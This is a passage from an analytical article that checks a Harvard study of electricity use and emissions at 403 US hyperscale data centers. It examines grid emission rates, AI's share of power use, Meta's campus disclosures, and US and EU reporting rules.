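In the three-plant example, the coal and gas plants together emit 3.6 million tons a year and generate 6,000 GWh, an average of 600 g/kWh. Applying that rate to all 100 GWh the data center uses gives 60,000 tons of emissions instead of 36,000. The fuel mix would still be 60% fossil, because the team calculates it separately, using each plant's share of generation. An error like this would explain how the emissions could fall by 42% while the fossil share stayed at 54%.

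The wording of the June preprint supports this reading. In describing the effect of newer eGRID data, Guidi and colleagues give PJM's "combustion CI" (carbon intensity) as 536 g/kWh. They put the fossil share of PJM's generation at about 60%. If 536 is the average for the fuel-burning plants, the average for all of PJM's electricity is about 322 g/kWh.

This would also explain most of the change in the share of demand in "dirtier" regions. PJM, which accounts for 46% of the sites' electricity, is well above the national average of 370 g/kWh at 536 g/kWh but below it at 322. Reclassifying PJM alone as below average would cut the share of demand in dirtier regions from 90% to about 44%. Reclassifying Oregon's sites too would cut it to about 31%, fairly close to the published figure of a quarter.

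Multiplying 545 g/kWh by the national fossil share of 54% gives 294 g/kWh, a little less than the published 314. The two figures should not match exactly, because the correction has to be made region by region. Regions that burn a lot of coal often have both a high combustion rate and a high fossil share, so the true average is higher than this national calculation suggests. Biomass plants also burn fuel, although the team does not count them as fossil.

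The suspected mistake was probably in the data or the code, because the formulas in the June preprint do not contain it. They divide the total emissions from all plants in a region by all the electricity assigned to those plants, which gives 360 g/kWh in the example. A program could unintentionally leave out nuclear plants and dams if, for instance, it discarded plants with a blank emission rate before taking the average.

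A switch to a newer edition of eGRID is a less likely explanation. The team could have made one, since EPA's *Detailed Data* (2025) lists a planned release of the 2024 edition for January 2026. But in the June preprint, replacing the 2022 data with the 2023 data lowered emissions by only 3%, so one more year of data would be very unlikely to lower them by 42%. A change that large in the power plants themselves would also have shown up in the fuel mix.

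The 2024 preprint may have the same problem. Its 105.59 million tons and 192.64 TWh work out to 548 g/kWh, almost exactly the June intensity. At the published paper's 314 g/kWh, the same electricity would have produced about 60 million tons. The 2024 sites were in somewhat different places, so the right intensity could be higher or lower than 314. Still, the preprint's emissions total is probably much too high.

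### What an annual grid average leaves out

Even with the right emission rates, the method assigns each data center its region's average annual electricity mix. Companies often object that this ignores the clean power they pay for. In a power purchase agreement, a company agrees to buy the output of a particular plant, such as a new wind farm, usually for many years. The plant may be far from the company's data centers, and its power mixes with power from other plants on the grid.

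Amazon, Microsoft and Google claim to match 100% of their electricity use with renewable energy. But Computing's *Built at any cost* notes that contracting for renewable energy is different from delivering it to the grid. Annual matching also lets a company count solar power generated in the afternoon against electricity its servers used at night.

Guidi and colleagues exclude these contracts unless someone can independently verify that the contracted generation matches the data center's use at the same time. This is called location-based accounting. The alternative, market-based accounting, credits the buyer for its contracts.

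The location-based method suits this study because it bases the estimate on the plants in each region. It still counts the contracted wind farm, since eGRID includes the farm's output once it is running, and that lowers the average emissions rate for every customer in the region. Giving the data center full credit as well would count the same clean power twice, unless the other customers' average was raised to compensate.

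Market-based totals can also be a poor indicator of how much electricity a company uses. According to Computing, Google reports higher market-based emissions from its purchased energy than Amazon's cloud business or Microsoft, despite having a fraction of their physical footprint.

The case for counting contracts is strongest when they lead to new plants. If a wind farm would not exist without Amazon's promise to buy its power, Amazon has reduced emissions, but the Harvard team did not credit that reduction to Amazon in its figures. Computing reports that Amazon's cloud business brought 2.7 gigawatts of capacity online in 2024. If those plants ran at a third of their capacity on average, they would generate nearly 8 TWh a year, about a tenth of what the 403 sites use. But a signed contract does not prove that the plant depended on it, and finding out would require a separate study of each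 project.

The annual average also leaves out hourly changes in carbon intensity. A region with a lot of solar power may have a low carbon intensity at noon and a much higher one after sunset. Data centers run day and night but need more cooling in hot weather, so their electricity use can rise when the grid is unusually clean or unusually dirty. Guidi and colleagues say this could raise or lower emissions, depending on the region.

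The team could have tested part of this with public hourly data on US generation and emissions from the project described in Ecosyste.ms' *Open Grid Emissions Initiative*. Those data would show how much the annual average misrepresents the emissions of a site that draws the same power all the time. Estimating the effect of cooling would be harder because it requires hourly load profiles for the buildings.

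On-site generation is a more serious gap for new data centers. Some companies install gas turbines or fuel cells beside a building, often because they can get these running sooner than a large grid connection. This electricity is called "behind the meter" because it never passes through the utility's meter. Guidi and colleagues acknowledge that eGRID may not fully represent this power.

The study discusses gaps in eGRID mainly as a reason its emissions estimate might be too high, because eGRID misses many small solar installations. Solar systems under one megawatt generated about 84.6 TWh in 2024, or roughly 2% of US electricity. For a data center that runs its own gas turbines, the estimate could easily be too low. If 5% of the 82 TWh came from on-site turbines that emit 550 g/kWh, total emissions would be about 1 million tons higher than the published central estimate. The effect would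 be small nationally but large at the few sites that rely on such turbines.

The June formulas also leave out the electricity lost in power lines, which EPA calls "grid gross loss" in its *Frequent Questions About eGRID*. Power plants have to generate slightly more than 100 kilowatt-hours to deliver 100. Accounting for a 5% loss would raise the central emissions estimate from 25.7 to about 27 million tons.

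The formulas also leave out trade between regions. When a balancing authority imports coal power from its neighbor, they make the electricity its customers use look cleaner than it is. Trade matters less in a territory as large as PJM's than in the small regions of the Northwest, where one public utility can be its own balancing authority.

The grid data are also slightly out of date, since they describe 2023 and the study period began in May 2024. If the grid kept getting cleaner at about the rate that the preprint's comparison of 2022 and 2023 suggests, the emissions estimate would be a few percent too high, which would roughly offset the error from leaving out power-line losses.

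### Average or marginal emissions?

The method divides up the emissions from power plants that are already running, which researchers call an attributional approach. A consequential approach would instead estimate how those emissions would change if a data center opened or closed. Researchers also describe this as the difference between average and marginal emission rates.

If the nuclear plant in the three-plant region already runs at full output when a new data center adds 100 GWh of demand, the gas or coal plant has to supply the extra electricity. Emissions rise by 40,000 tons if gas supplies all of it and by 100,000 tons if coal does. The average method assigns the data center 36,000 tons in either case.

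Average rates are the natural choice for dividing responsibility. The region's three plants emit 3.6 million tons a year, and if every customer uses the average rate, the customers' emissions add up to that total. If every customer used the coal plant's rate because coal was the marginal source, they would add up to 10 million tons, nearly three times what the plants emit. Average rates also treat old and new customers alike, and researchers can calculate them from public records without deciding what would have happened without the data center.

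The drawback is that many practical decisions, such as whether a state should approve a data center, depend on how emissions would change as a result, and the region's existing nuclear plants may have little effect on that change. Guidi and colleagues write that decisions about when or where to operate a new data center should use consequential methods, which they leave for future research.

Those methods are also uncertain, because nobody can observe which plant would have run less without a data center. Researchers have to model it, and the answer depends on the time span. Over an hour, an existing gas plant may increase its output. Over ten years, steady new demand may lead a utility to build a solar farm or a gas plant, or to keep an old coal plant open. EPA publishes "nonbaseload" emission rates as a rough guide to the plants that respond to changes in demand, but these rates describe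 existing plants, so they can't be used to predict what companies will build.

In *Protocols, rates, factors, attribution, accounting, oh my!*, Phillips and Kelsey survey US resources for calculating emissions and find no consensus on which one provides the "ground truth" for decisions about energy use.

The marginal figure for the 403 sites could be much higher than 25.7 million tons. In a 2024 side calculation, the team counted only plants likely to respond to demand and got 101 million tons, which works out to about 524 g/kWh. At that rate, the sites' 82 TWh would produce about 43 million tons. This is a rough guide because the earlier study used older grid data and different sites.

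That figure is close to the June preprint's 44.6 million tons, possibly because the plants that respond to extra demand mostly burn fuel, so an average over fuel-burning plants will often resemble a marginal rate. This would also explain why the team's average and marginal totals were so similar in 2024. If the average had included every plant, the marginal total would probably have been far higher than the average one.

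The distinction matters for Dominici's claim about location. She writes that electricity in Wyoming carried more than twice the carbon of electricity in Oregon, and that where a company builds a data center "shapes its climate impact almost as much as what it does." The comparison of the two states' average electricity is sound, but it doesn't show that building in Oregon instead of Wyoming would halve a new site's emissions. The output of Oregon's dams depends on how much water the rivers carry, so they cannot produce more electricity just because a data center opens. If gas plants supplied the additional power in both states, the difference in emissions could be small.

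## How much of the electricity was used for AI

Guidi and colleagues did not estimate how much of the 82 TWh went to AI. The total also covers web searches, company records storage, video streaming and ordinary business software at the 403 sites. The team says that it cannot separate AI from general-purpose computing with its data and that operators do not publish the mix at each site. Some headlines still called the sites "AI data centers", which could easily lead readers to think that AI used the full 82 TWh.

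The 82 TWh total also leaves out AI that ran outside the 403 data centers, so AI's national electricity use is not simply a part of it. Some of the 272 sites the study dropped probably ran AI, especially the newer ones. A data center that an AI company runs for itself may not meet the study's definition of hyperscale, and universities and banks have their own AI servers.

Guidi and colleagues argue that AI-specialized sites have a limited effect on the total because there are few of them. The argument is weak because a few sites can use a lot of electricity. They write in their supplement that total load matters more than the number of data centers. AI also doesn't need a specialized site, since a cloud company can put GPUs in one hall and web servers in the next.

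### Why images and capacity could not settle the split

A building full of GPUs and one full of web servers can both pass the team's imagery review, and a company can replace one kind of server with the other without changing how the roof looks.

AI servers draw more power per square meter than other servers, so a site's power density is a better clue to whether it runs AI than its capacity is. Electrical equipment with a capacity of 36 MW can supply either kind of server. But density varies widely among the sites, and some of the floor areas used to calculate it may be too low.

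The preprint's "AI-weighted" scenario sets every site's average load at 0.70, whatever its computers are doing, so it does not estimate AI's share of the electricity. The 17 TWh difference between the central and highest scenarios is not AI's electricity use either. For example, if a fifth of the capacity trained AI models at a load coefficient of 0.75 and the rest ran conventional servers at 0.58, the total would be about 87 TWh. That is only 5 TWh above the central estimate, but AI would account for 21 TWh of the total.

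A building full of AI inference servers could draw a smaller share of its capacity than a conventional data center, if a figure from Smith and colleagues is right. They assumed that inference servers are busy less than 20% of the time, rather than the 40% Berkeley Lab had assumed, because companies install enough of them to meet peak demand.

### Counting chips

Several researchers have estimated AI's electricity use directly, and one approach starts with chip manufacturing capacity. Many advanced AI chips need chip-on-wafer-on-substrate packaging, which mounts a processor next to its memory. Capacity for this manufacturing step limits how many AI servers companies can build. In *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025) forecast chip manufacturing capacity and converted it into a number of servers.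 They then assumed what share of the servers would go to the United States and multiplied that number by the power per server and by PUE.

Their central estimate for US AI servers, including cooling, is 174 TWh a year, with a range of 147 to 245 TWh across five scenarios. These figures are averages for 2024 through 2030, and they expect the number of servers to grow steeply over that period, so the averages are of little use for estimating consumption in 2024–25.

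Guidi and colleagues write in their preprint that AI servers could emit 24–44 million tons of carbon dioxide "between 2024 and 2030", which misleadingly sounds like a total for the whole period. Xiao and colleagues, whose work they are describing, give that range as *annual* emissions, so the seven-year total would be roughly 170 to 310 million tons.

Their forecast depends heavily on a few inputs, including how long servers last, how much power they draw when idle and how many end up in the United States. Adjusting one of these can change the energy forecast by up to 40%. A forecast based on manufacturing can also count chips still waiting for a building with enough power.

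Smith and colleagues use chip shipments instead of factory capacity. Their data show just over 7 million AI chips shipped in 2024. About 73% were GPUs, and the rest were custom chips, such as those Google and Meta design for themselves.

These numbers are uncertain because nobody counts every chip. Market analysts estimate the count partly by dividing sales revenue by an estimated average price. Companies that design their own chips rarely say how many they have installed. Since Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, analysts have also cut their forecasts of 2030 shipments by as much as half while raising their revenue forecasts, because they now expect fewer but more powerful chips.

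### From a million chips to terawatt-hours

Even an exact count of AI chips would leave a lot of room for error in estimating their electricity use. The example below uses one million of Nvidia's H100s, which were among the most common AI chips shipped in 2024. Most of the inputs come from Smith and colleagues, and the H100 server figures come from Newkirk's model.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
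| Number of chips | 1,000,000 | Chosen for the example |
| Chips per server | 8 | Public product design |
| Rated maximum per server | 10.2 kW | Public specification |
| Working power per server | 8.5 kW | Based on published tests |
| Idle power | 20% of rated maximum (2.04 kW) | Laboratory measurements, assumed to hold for commercial sites |
| Time working, training | 80% | Assumed, on industry advice |
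| Time working, inference | 16% | Assumed, on industry advice |
| PUE | 1.145 | Modeled average for US sites with AI equipment |

The million chips fill 125,000 servers. If all of them train models, the average power per server is

(0.80 × 8.5) + (0.20 × 2.04) = 7.2 kW

and the electricity use for the year is

125,000 × 7.2 kW × 1.145 × 8,760 hours = 9.0 TWh

If the same servers only answer users' requests, they average 3.1 kW and use 3.9 TWh. Smith and colleagues assume training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024. With that split, the million chips would use about 4.8 TWh.

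Someone who simply multiplied the number of servers by their rated maximum would get 12.8 TWh, more than three times the inference figure.

The least certain inputs are those that only operators can observe, such as how much power AI servers draw when idle. Industry experts told Berkeley Lab that it might be as much as 50% of rated power, since companies may keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure, at least for servers as they leave the factory. Using 50% instead of 20% raises the estimate for inference from 3.9 to 7.1 TWh.

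Multiplying these results by seven to cover all the chips shipped in 2024 would also be wrong. In Smith and colleagues' model, a server with six custom chips averages 950 watts, or about 160 watts per chip, while the H100s in the example average 380 to 900 watts each, including their share of the server's power.

### Splitting the US total by type of server

Smith and colleagues estimate that 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers running in the United States in 2024 had AI chips. Most were probably much smaller than the eight-chip server in the example. Of the less advanced GPUs shipped that year, 27% went into servers with two GPUs and 37% into servers with eight. About half of the servers that received these GPUs had two, and only a sixth had eight.

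If the 4.2 million servers averaged 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, which is a guess based on this mix, they used 37 to 55 TWh in 2024. With cooling and other overhead, the total would be about 42 to 63 TWh, or 22–33% of Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for all US data centers.

Sorting by server type separates AI from other work only approximately. Some AI runs on servers without accelerator chips such as GPUs, and GPUs also run scientific simulations and render graphics. Smith and colleagues include a category for AI servers without accelerator chips, but the calculation above leaves it out.

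Berkeley Lab (2025) said in a news release that the rise in data centers' power demand between 2017 and 2023 was "largely due to the growth in AI servers". This slightly overstates AI's share, because GPU servers accounted for only about 40 TWh of an increase of at least 100 TWh, or perhaps half of the increase if their cooling is included.

### The United Nations University's "fifth"

In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, published by a United Nations University institute in June 2026, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI used just over 20% of the world's data center electricity in 2025, or about 93 of 448 TWh.

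Aczel and colleagues took their figure for AI's electricity use from a press release by the research company Gartner (2025), which projected that "AI-optimized servers" would use 93 TWh, or 21% of the total. They describe the same quantity as the electricity use of "AI workloads". Their figure therefore should not count as independent confirmation of Gartner's.

Gartner (2026) updated its forecast a week after the university's report came out:

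| Worldwide electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized servers | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 |
| Total | 447 | 565 | 702 |
| AI-optimized servers' share | 21% | 31% | 37% |

AI's share was about a fifth in 2025 but is closer to a third in 2026. These shares leave out the electricity used to cool AI servers, because Gartner lists cooling separately. AI servers used 33% of all *server* electricity in 2025, so dividing cooling and other infrastructure in proportion would raise their share of the total from 21% to 33%. That is probably too high, since AI sites tend to have efficient cooling. With Berkeley Lab's PUE of 1.145, the share would be about 24%.

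Applying the 21% to the Harvard team's central estimate would give 17 TWh for AI, but the years don't match. Gartner's growth rates imply that AI servers used only about 52 TWh worldwide in 2024, or 13% of the total. The share would be around 16% for May 2024 to April 2025. But US hyperscale sites probably do more AI work than the average data center worldwide.

Gartner's figures are also hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's. The rough calculation above gives 37 to 55 TWh for US AI servers in 2024, excluding cooling, while Gartner's figures imply 52 TWh for the entire world. Either the United States had nearly all of the world's AI servers, or the two organizations count very different things or assume very different power use. Gartner does not explain its method in its press releases.

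### Estimating one campus at a time

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by starting with individual sites. It defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. Its researchers combine estimates based on cooling equipment with permits and hardware specifications.

One example is a Google campus in Nebraska. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page puts its IT power at 237 MW and its computing power at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. The campus uses several generations of Google's own chips, so the H100 figure is a measure of computing power rather than a chip count. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW. At 8.5 kW per eight-H100 server, 904,000 actual H100s would draw about 960 MW, more than twice as much.

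According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch AI's data, most estimates of a site's computing capacity are based on its peak power and the efficiency of the most common chips, so chip counts are usually not independent evidence about power. Only a few sites, such as Colossus 1 and 2, have disclosed their chips.

Epoch AI's figures also describe power at full load, so converting them to annual electricity use requires assuming a load coefficient, as the Harvard team did. With 20% overhead, the Omaha campus would need about 284 MW. It would use 1.4 TWh a year at a load coefficient of 0.58 and 1.9 TWh at 0.75.

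The capacity estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's typical error is a factor of up to 1.4, which would put Omaha anywhere from about 170 to 330 MW, although its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the method works "within surprisingly narrow margins". The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

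The method's main limitation for a national estimate is that Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centers, so adding up its sites would miss GPUs in ordinary cloud buildings. The method is more useful for showing how quickly a few sites can change total electricity use. TechSpot reported an Epoch AI estimate of about 691 MW for Prometheus, a campus Meta is building in Ohio. If that figure covers the whole facility, the campus would use about 3.5 TWh a year at a load coefficient of 0.58. The Harvard team's central estimate for all 38 Ohio sites in its study was 9 TWh.

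### Which figures can be compared with 82 TWh

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Comparable with 82 TWh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, 192 TWh | All US data centers | 2024 | Yes, as a national total |
| Rough calculation from their server data, 42–63 TWh | US servers with AI chips, including cooling | 2024 | Partly, because many of the servers are outside the 403 sites |
| Xiao and colleagues, 174 TWh a year | US AI servers, including cooling | Average for 2024–2030 | No |
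| Gartner, 95 TWh | AI servers worldwide, without cooling | 2025 | No |
| Epoch AI, 237 MW | Computing equipment at one campus | September 2026 | No, because it measures power |

Xiao and colleagues' central estimate of emissions is 26.8 million tons a year, almost the same as the 25.7 million tons in the Harvard team's published paper. The match is a coincidence, because Xiao and colleagues assume more than twice as much electricity, from a future grid with about half the carbon intensity.

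The server data offer the closest available estimate of AI's share at the 403 sites, but using them requires one more assumption, about where the AI servers are. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report splits them evenly between hyperscale and large colocation sites. On that assumption, hyperscale sites used about 21 to 32 TWh for AI in 2024, equal to between a quarter and two-fifths of the 82 TWh. The true share for the 403 sites could be lower, because some of that AI ran at hyperscale sites missing from the sample. It could also be higher, because the sample includes some colocation sites and because the even split is a guess. If hyperscale sites had three-quarters of the AI servers, the same calculation would give 32 to 47 TWh.

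## What operators disclose and what the law requires

The companies that run the largest data centers know how much electricity each one uses, because they pay the bills. Some publish part of this information in annual environmental reports, but only Meta's figures allow even a rough test of the Harvard study.

### What the companies publish

Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) lists the electricity use of every operating data center campus the company owns. Meta's data centers worldwide used 18.1 TWh in 2024. Fifteen US campuses accounted for 12.8 TWh of that, and three European campuses for 2.1 TWh. The accounting firm Ernst & Young provided limited assurance, a lighter check than a full audit, for some of Meta's environmental figures.

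Nearly all the rest, 3.1 TWh, went to data centers that Meta leases, whose use it reports as one worldwide total. Leased sites used 1.1 TWh in 2022, so the electricity use that Meta reports in the least detail is growing quickly. Some of the growth may come from an accounting change in 2023, when Meta moved the emissions from leased sites' overhead electricity into a different category.

Google's data centers used 42 TWh worldwide in 2025, up 38.4% in a year, according to S&P Global (2026). The whole company used 43.6 TWh, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026). The web page that introduces Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) has six headline numbers, including clean energy contracts and recycled waste, but not electricity use. Google told the news site Axios that its data center in Mesa, Arizona, runs on 86% clean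 electricity (*Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring*, 2026), but that percentage doesn't show how much electricity the site uses.

Amazon and Microsoft also emphasize percentages, claiming to match 100% of their electricity use with renewable energy. Amazon makes this claim for 2025 too, according to Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026). These claims don't show how much electricity the companies use, because a company can match 10 TWh or 100 TWh in full. *Computing* had to use outside estimates even to count the companies' data centers, and put Amazon's at about 900 worldwide and Microsoft's at 400 or more.

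The totals from Google and Meta are too broad to confirm the study's central estimate of 82 TWh. Google's growth rate implies that its data centers used about 30 TWh in 2024. Meta's own US campuses used roughly 70% of its data center electricity. If Google's US share was also 70%, the two companies used about 34 TWh in the United States. That would leave 48 TWh of the central estimate for Amazon, Microsoft and every other operator, or 34 TWh under the study's lowest scenario. Either figure could be right for the 403 sites, since nobody outside the study team knows which Google and Meta buildings are among them.

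The reports are more informative about cooling. Meta's average PUE was 1.08 in 2024, so about 93% of its data centers' electricity reached the computers. Google says its data centers use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026). If the industry's average PUE is 1.4, as Berkeley Lab estimated for 2023, Google's would be about 1.07.

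Both figures are well below the regional average PUEs of 1.18 to 1.42 that the Harvard team used to check its load coefficient. With a PUE of 1.08, the team's formula gives a coefficient of 0.49 instead of 0.59, or about 69 TWh for the 403 sites. This probably overstates the effect of a lower PUE, because a building with efficient cooling also needs less electrical capacity. Still, the low figures are another reason to give the team's check little weight.

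On-site generation supplied only about 0.05% of Google's electricity in 2025 (0.02 TWh), and Meta got more than 99% of its 2024 electricity from the grid. On-site generation could grow quickly. Techstrong reports that the data center developer Crusoe has filed for a 933 MW gas plant at a Texas Panhandle campus where Google is the main tenant.

### Testing the load assumption against Meta's campuses

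The Harvard team had to assume a load coefficient, but anyone with a site's metered electricity use and capacity could calculate it from the study's formula. Meta's index gives electricity use but not capacity, so the table instead shows the capacity each campus would need for its 2024 electricity use to fit each of three scenarios from the study.

| Campus | Use in 2024 (GWh) | Average load (MW) | Capacity if *u* = 0.70 (MW) | Capacity if *u* = 0.58 (MW) | Capacity if *u* = 0.48 (MW) |
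|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prineville, Oregon | 1,728 | 197 | 282 | 340 | 411 |
| Altoona, Iowa | 1,585 | 181 | 259 | 312 | 377 |
| Sarpy, Nebraska | 1,258 | 144 | 205 | 248 | 299 |
| Henrico, Virginia | 949 | 108 | 155 | 187 | 226 |
| Forest City, North Carolina | 536 | 61 | 87 | 105 | 127 |
| All 15 US campuses | 12,775 | 1,458 | 2,083 | 2,514 | 3,038 |

If Baxtel's capacities for the Prineville buildings add up to about 340 MW, the campus fits the central scenario. If the sum is below 282 MW, even the highest scenario is too low for Prineville, and if it is above 411 MW, even the lowest is too high.

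The Harvard team has Baxtel's capacities and could do this calculation for all of Meta's campuses in the sample. It might be able to publish the average coefficient without revealing any site's record. Thirteen of the 15 campuses were already running in 2023. If coefficients typically vary by 0.12 from one campus to the next, those 13 would give an average accurate to within about 0.07. That average would describe only Meta, and a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers may load its buildings differently.

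Anyone who tries the test has to make sure the capacities and electricity figures cover the same buildings. Meta reports by campus, while some of the team's 403 sites are single buildings. Suppose a campus has five equal buildings and an average load of 58% of capacity, but the list includes only four of them. Dividing the whole campus's electricity by the capacity of four buildings gives a coefficient of 0.73, above the study's range.

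The periods also differ, because Meta's figures are for calendar 2024 and the study's year began four months later. Electricity use at Meta's US campuses rose by 20% from 2023 to 2024. At that pace, moving the period four months later would add about 6% to electricity use, enough to raise a coefficient from 0.55 to 0.58.

Construction can cause a much larger error. Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, had an average load of about 60 MW in 2024. Dividing that load by Epoch AI's 691 MW estimate for Prometheus, which Meta has since been building there, gives a load coefficient of 0.09, which would not show how heavily the older buildings were used.

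Using a single load coefficient is also risky in a period of fast growth, as Meta's campuses illustrate. Seven of the 13 campuses open in 2023 used at least 20% more electricity the next year. The campus in Huntsville, Alabama, used 85 GWh in 2021 and 866 GWh in 2024. If its capacity was 170 MW throughout, its load coefficient rose from 0.06 in 2021 to 0.25 in 2022, 0.41 in 2023 and 0.58 in 2024. Meta may have added buildings during those years, in which case the true coefficients were steadier.

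Electricity use at older campuses usually changed less. Forest City's stayed between 493 and 595 GWh a year for five years, but New Albany's fell by a third in 2024, from 793 to 521 GWh. If capacity stayed the same, a drop of that size would take a campus from 0.58 of its capacity to 0.38, which is below all four of the study's scenarios.

### What Meta's figures suggest about carbon

Meta also publishes location-based emissions for each campus. These are more useful for testing the study's carbon figures than its load assumption, because the carbon comparison doesn't require capacities. Emissions for the 15 US campuses total 4.5 million tons, or 354 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is fairly close to the 314 grams in the published paper and far below the 545 in the June preprint. Meta counts all greenhouse gases, and its campuses are not spread across the country like the 403 sites, but neither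 difference is likely to explain the large gap with the preprint.

The figures for Oregon support the same conclusion. Meta's emissions at Prineville work out to 288 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the June preprint implied about 445 for the state's data centers.

Meta's figures work out to emissions of about 269 grams per kilowatt-hour in Henrico and 416 in New Albany. Both are in PJM, for which the Harvard study uses a single figure. The choice of region matters because Virginia has so many of the sites. If PJM's average is about 322 grams, as the June preprint's fuel mix suggests, switching to Meta's Virginia figure would lower the emissions estimate for that state's 21 TWh by about 1.1 million tons.

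### Why the team did without company reports

Dominici doesn't explain in detail why the team avoided company reports, but there were good reasons to. Most company totals are worldwide, but the team needed to link individual sites to power plants. Companies also differ in what they count. According to Computing, much of Oracle's infrastructure sits inside data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so adding up the four companies' reports could count some electricity twice or miss it.

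Emissions figures are even harder to combine. Meta's purchased electricity for data centers produced 5.9 million tons of emissions in 2024 by the location-based method, but 135 tons after counting the company's clean-power contracts. Both figures follow accepted accounting rules, but only the first is comparable with the Harvard team's estimates.

Because the team did not use the reports, it could treat every operator the same way, including colocation companies and others that publish little. It also did not rely on companies that benefit from looking efficient, except indirectly through Baxtel.

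As a result, the study contains no comparison with metered electricity, even where readings were public. Meta's 12.8 TWh would be about 16% of the central estimate if the sample includes all of Meta's US campuses. The team could have kept the reports out of its calculation and still compared its results with them. That comparison would have been stronger evidence for the load coefficient than the PUE check.

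### What US law requires

The United States has not had a national survey of data center electricity use, but the government took two steps toward one in late 2026. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency that collects energy statistics, took the first.

The EIA began with three voluntary pilot studies in March: one in Texas, one in Washington state, and one covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies that operate data centers in those places and asked each one about at least one site. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency said the pilots asked about annual electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, year of construction, PUE and servers, though not every site would get every question (EIA, 2026). The agency planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by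 a mandatory survey.

On November 27, the agency proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover data centers designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment and collect about 1,400 responses a year. The agency estimates the total cost to respondents at about $1.16 million, or a little over $800 each. It plans to run the survey in 2027 to collect 2026 data, and is accepting comments until January 26.

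Voltgrid News also reports that the notice doesn't state whether companies would have to respond, although the agency had earlier planned a mandatory survey. A voluntary survey could have the same problem as the Harvard sample, because the most secretive companies would be the least likely to respond.

Even a complete survey would not allow a direct check of the 403 sites, because the agency would publish only combined figures and the first year of data would be 2026. The survey could still provide a much better load coefficient if the form asks for capacity and the agency publishes average use for large sites, which it could do without revealing anything about individual buildings.

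The second step was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a law mostly about permits for energy projects. The Senate passed it 62–33, and President Trump signed it on December 3, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). The White House presents it as a way to lower electricity costs in *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026).

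The provision relevant to data centers applies to utilities. Before the House vote, Edwards explained in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026) that utilities would have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately from other sales. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that the law requires EIA to change Form 861, on which utilities already report their sales each year.

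Utility sales are metered, so these reports could eventually replace much of the modeling. They would not include electricity that a data center generates for itself. They also wouldn't distinguish a hyperscale site from a small one unless the new form has a field for size. But if EIA publishes the figures by utility, the figure for a utility that serves only one large data center would be close to that site's use.

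The same outlet reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, has approved a requirement that utilities list customers of 50 MW or more in a registry of large loads. Only about a quarter of the sites in the February draft by Guidi and colleagues reach that threshold. The registry will cover more of them if it counts a campus of several buildings as one customer.

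### States and the European Union

State rules vary widely. Devtake's *US government is about to make data centers show their power bills* reports that state legislators introduced more than 200 bills related to data centers in 2025, and over 40 became law. Those bills cover many subjects besides disclosure, so the count doesn't show how many states collect electricity data. Members of Congress are also pressing for local information. In April, Senator Wyden's office (2026) wrote to Meta about how data centers affect communities in Oregon, which has more than 100 of the facilities.

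The European Union already requires reporting. Since 2024, its Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a European database. The proposed US survey's threshold is twice as high, and both are far below the tens of megawatts in the Harvard study's definition. The European database publishes combined figures but keeps individual sites' figures confidential, as the planned US one would. Someone repeating the Harvard study in Europe would have a better national total to compare with, but would still have to estimate each building's electricity use.

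### The arguments over secrecy

Companies have a reasonable commercial case for keeping electricity data private. Electricity use rises with computing, so a rival who saw monthly readings for an AI campus could work out when new chips arrived and how busy they were. A landowner or power supplier who knew how urgently a company needed capacity could ask for a higher price.

Security is another concern. A list of data centers' addresses, capacities and grid connections would help an attacker find the sites where damage would spread furthest. Banks, hospitals and government agencies also use these data centers.

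Customer contracts may be the biggest obstacle to disclosure. When a colocation company rents a whole building to one tenant, publishing the building's electricity use means publishing the tenant's. Utilities also normally treat each customer's consumption as private, and a large data center may be the only customer of its size in the area. The Harvard team had to accept similar limits to get its site records.

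The case for disclosure is largely that customers can pay for it when utilities forecast data center demand badly. Utilities build power plants and transmission lines years before they need them and recover much of the cost from customers. Households can pay for unused equipment if a utility overestimates demand, and electricity may become scarce and expensive if it underestimates demand.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA to require annual reporting, arguing in a letter that poor data on large loads put grid planning at risk (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They also cited a March 2026 pledge by seven technology companies to "build, bring, or buy" the power for their new demand. Without knowing how much electricity the companies use, the public can't tell whether they are keeping that pledge.

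In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group ARI says Congress set up what became EIA during the energy shortages of the 1970s because officials needed better information. ARI sees a similar need now that demand is rising quickly, and wants mandatory reports that separate computing from cooling and AI training from inference.

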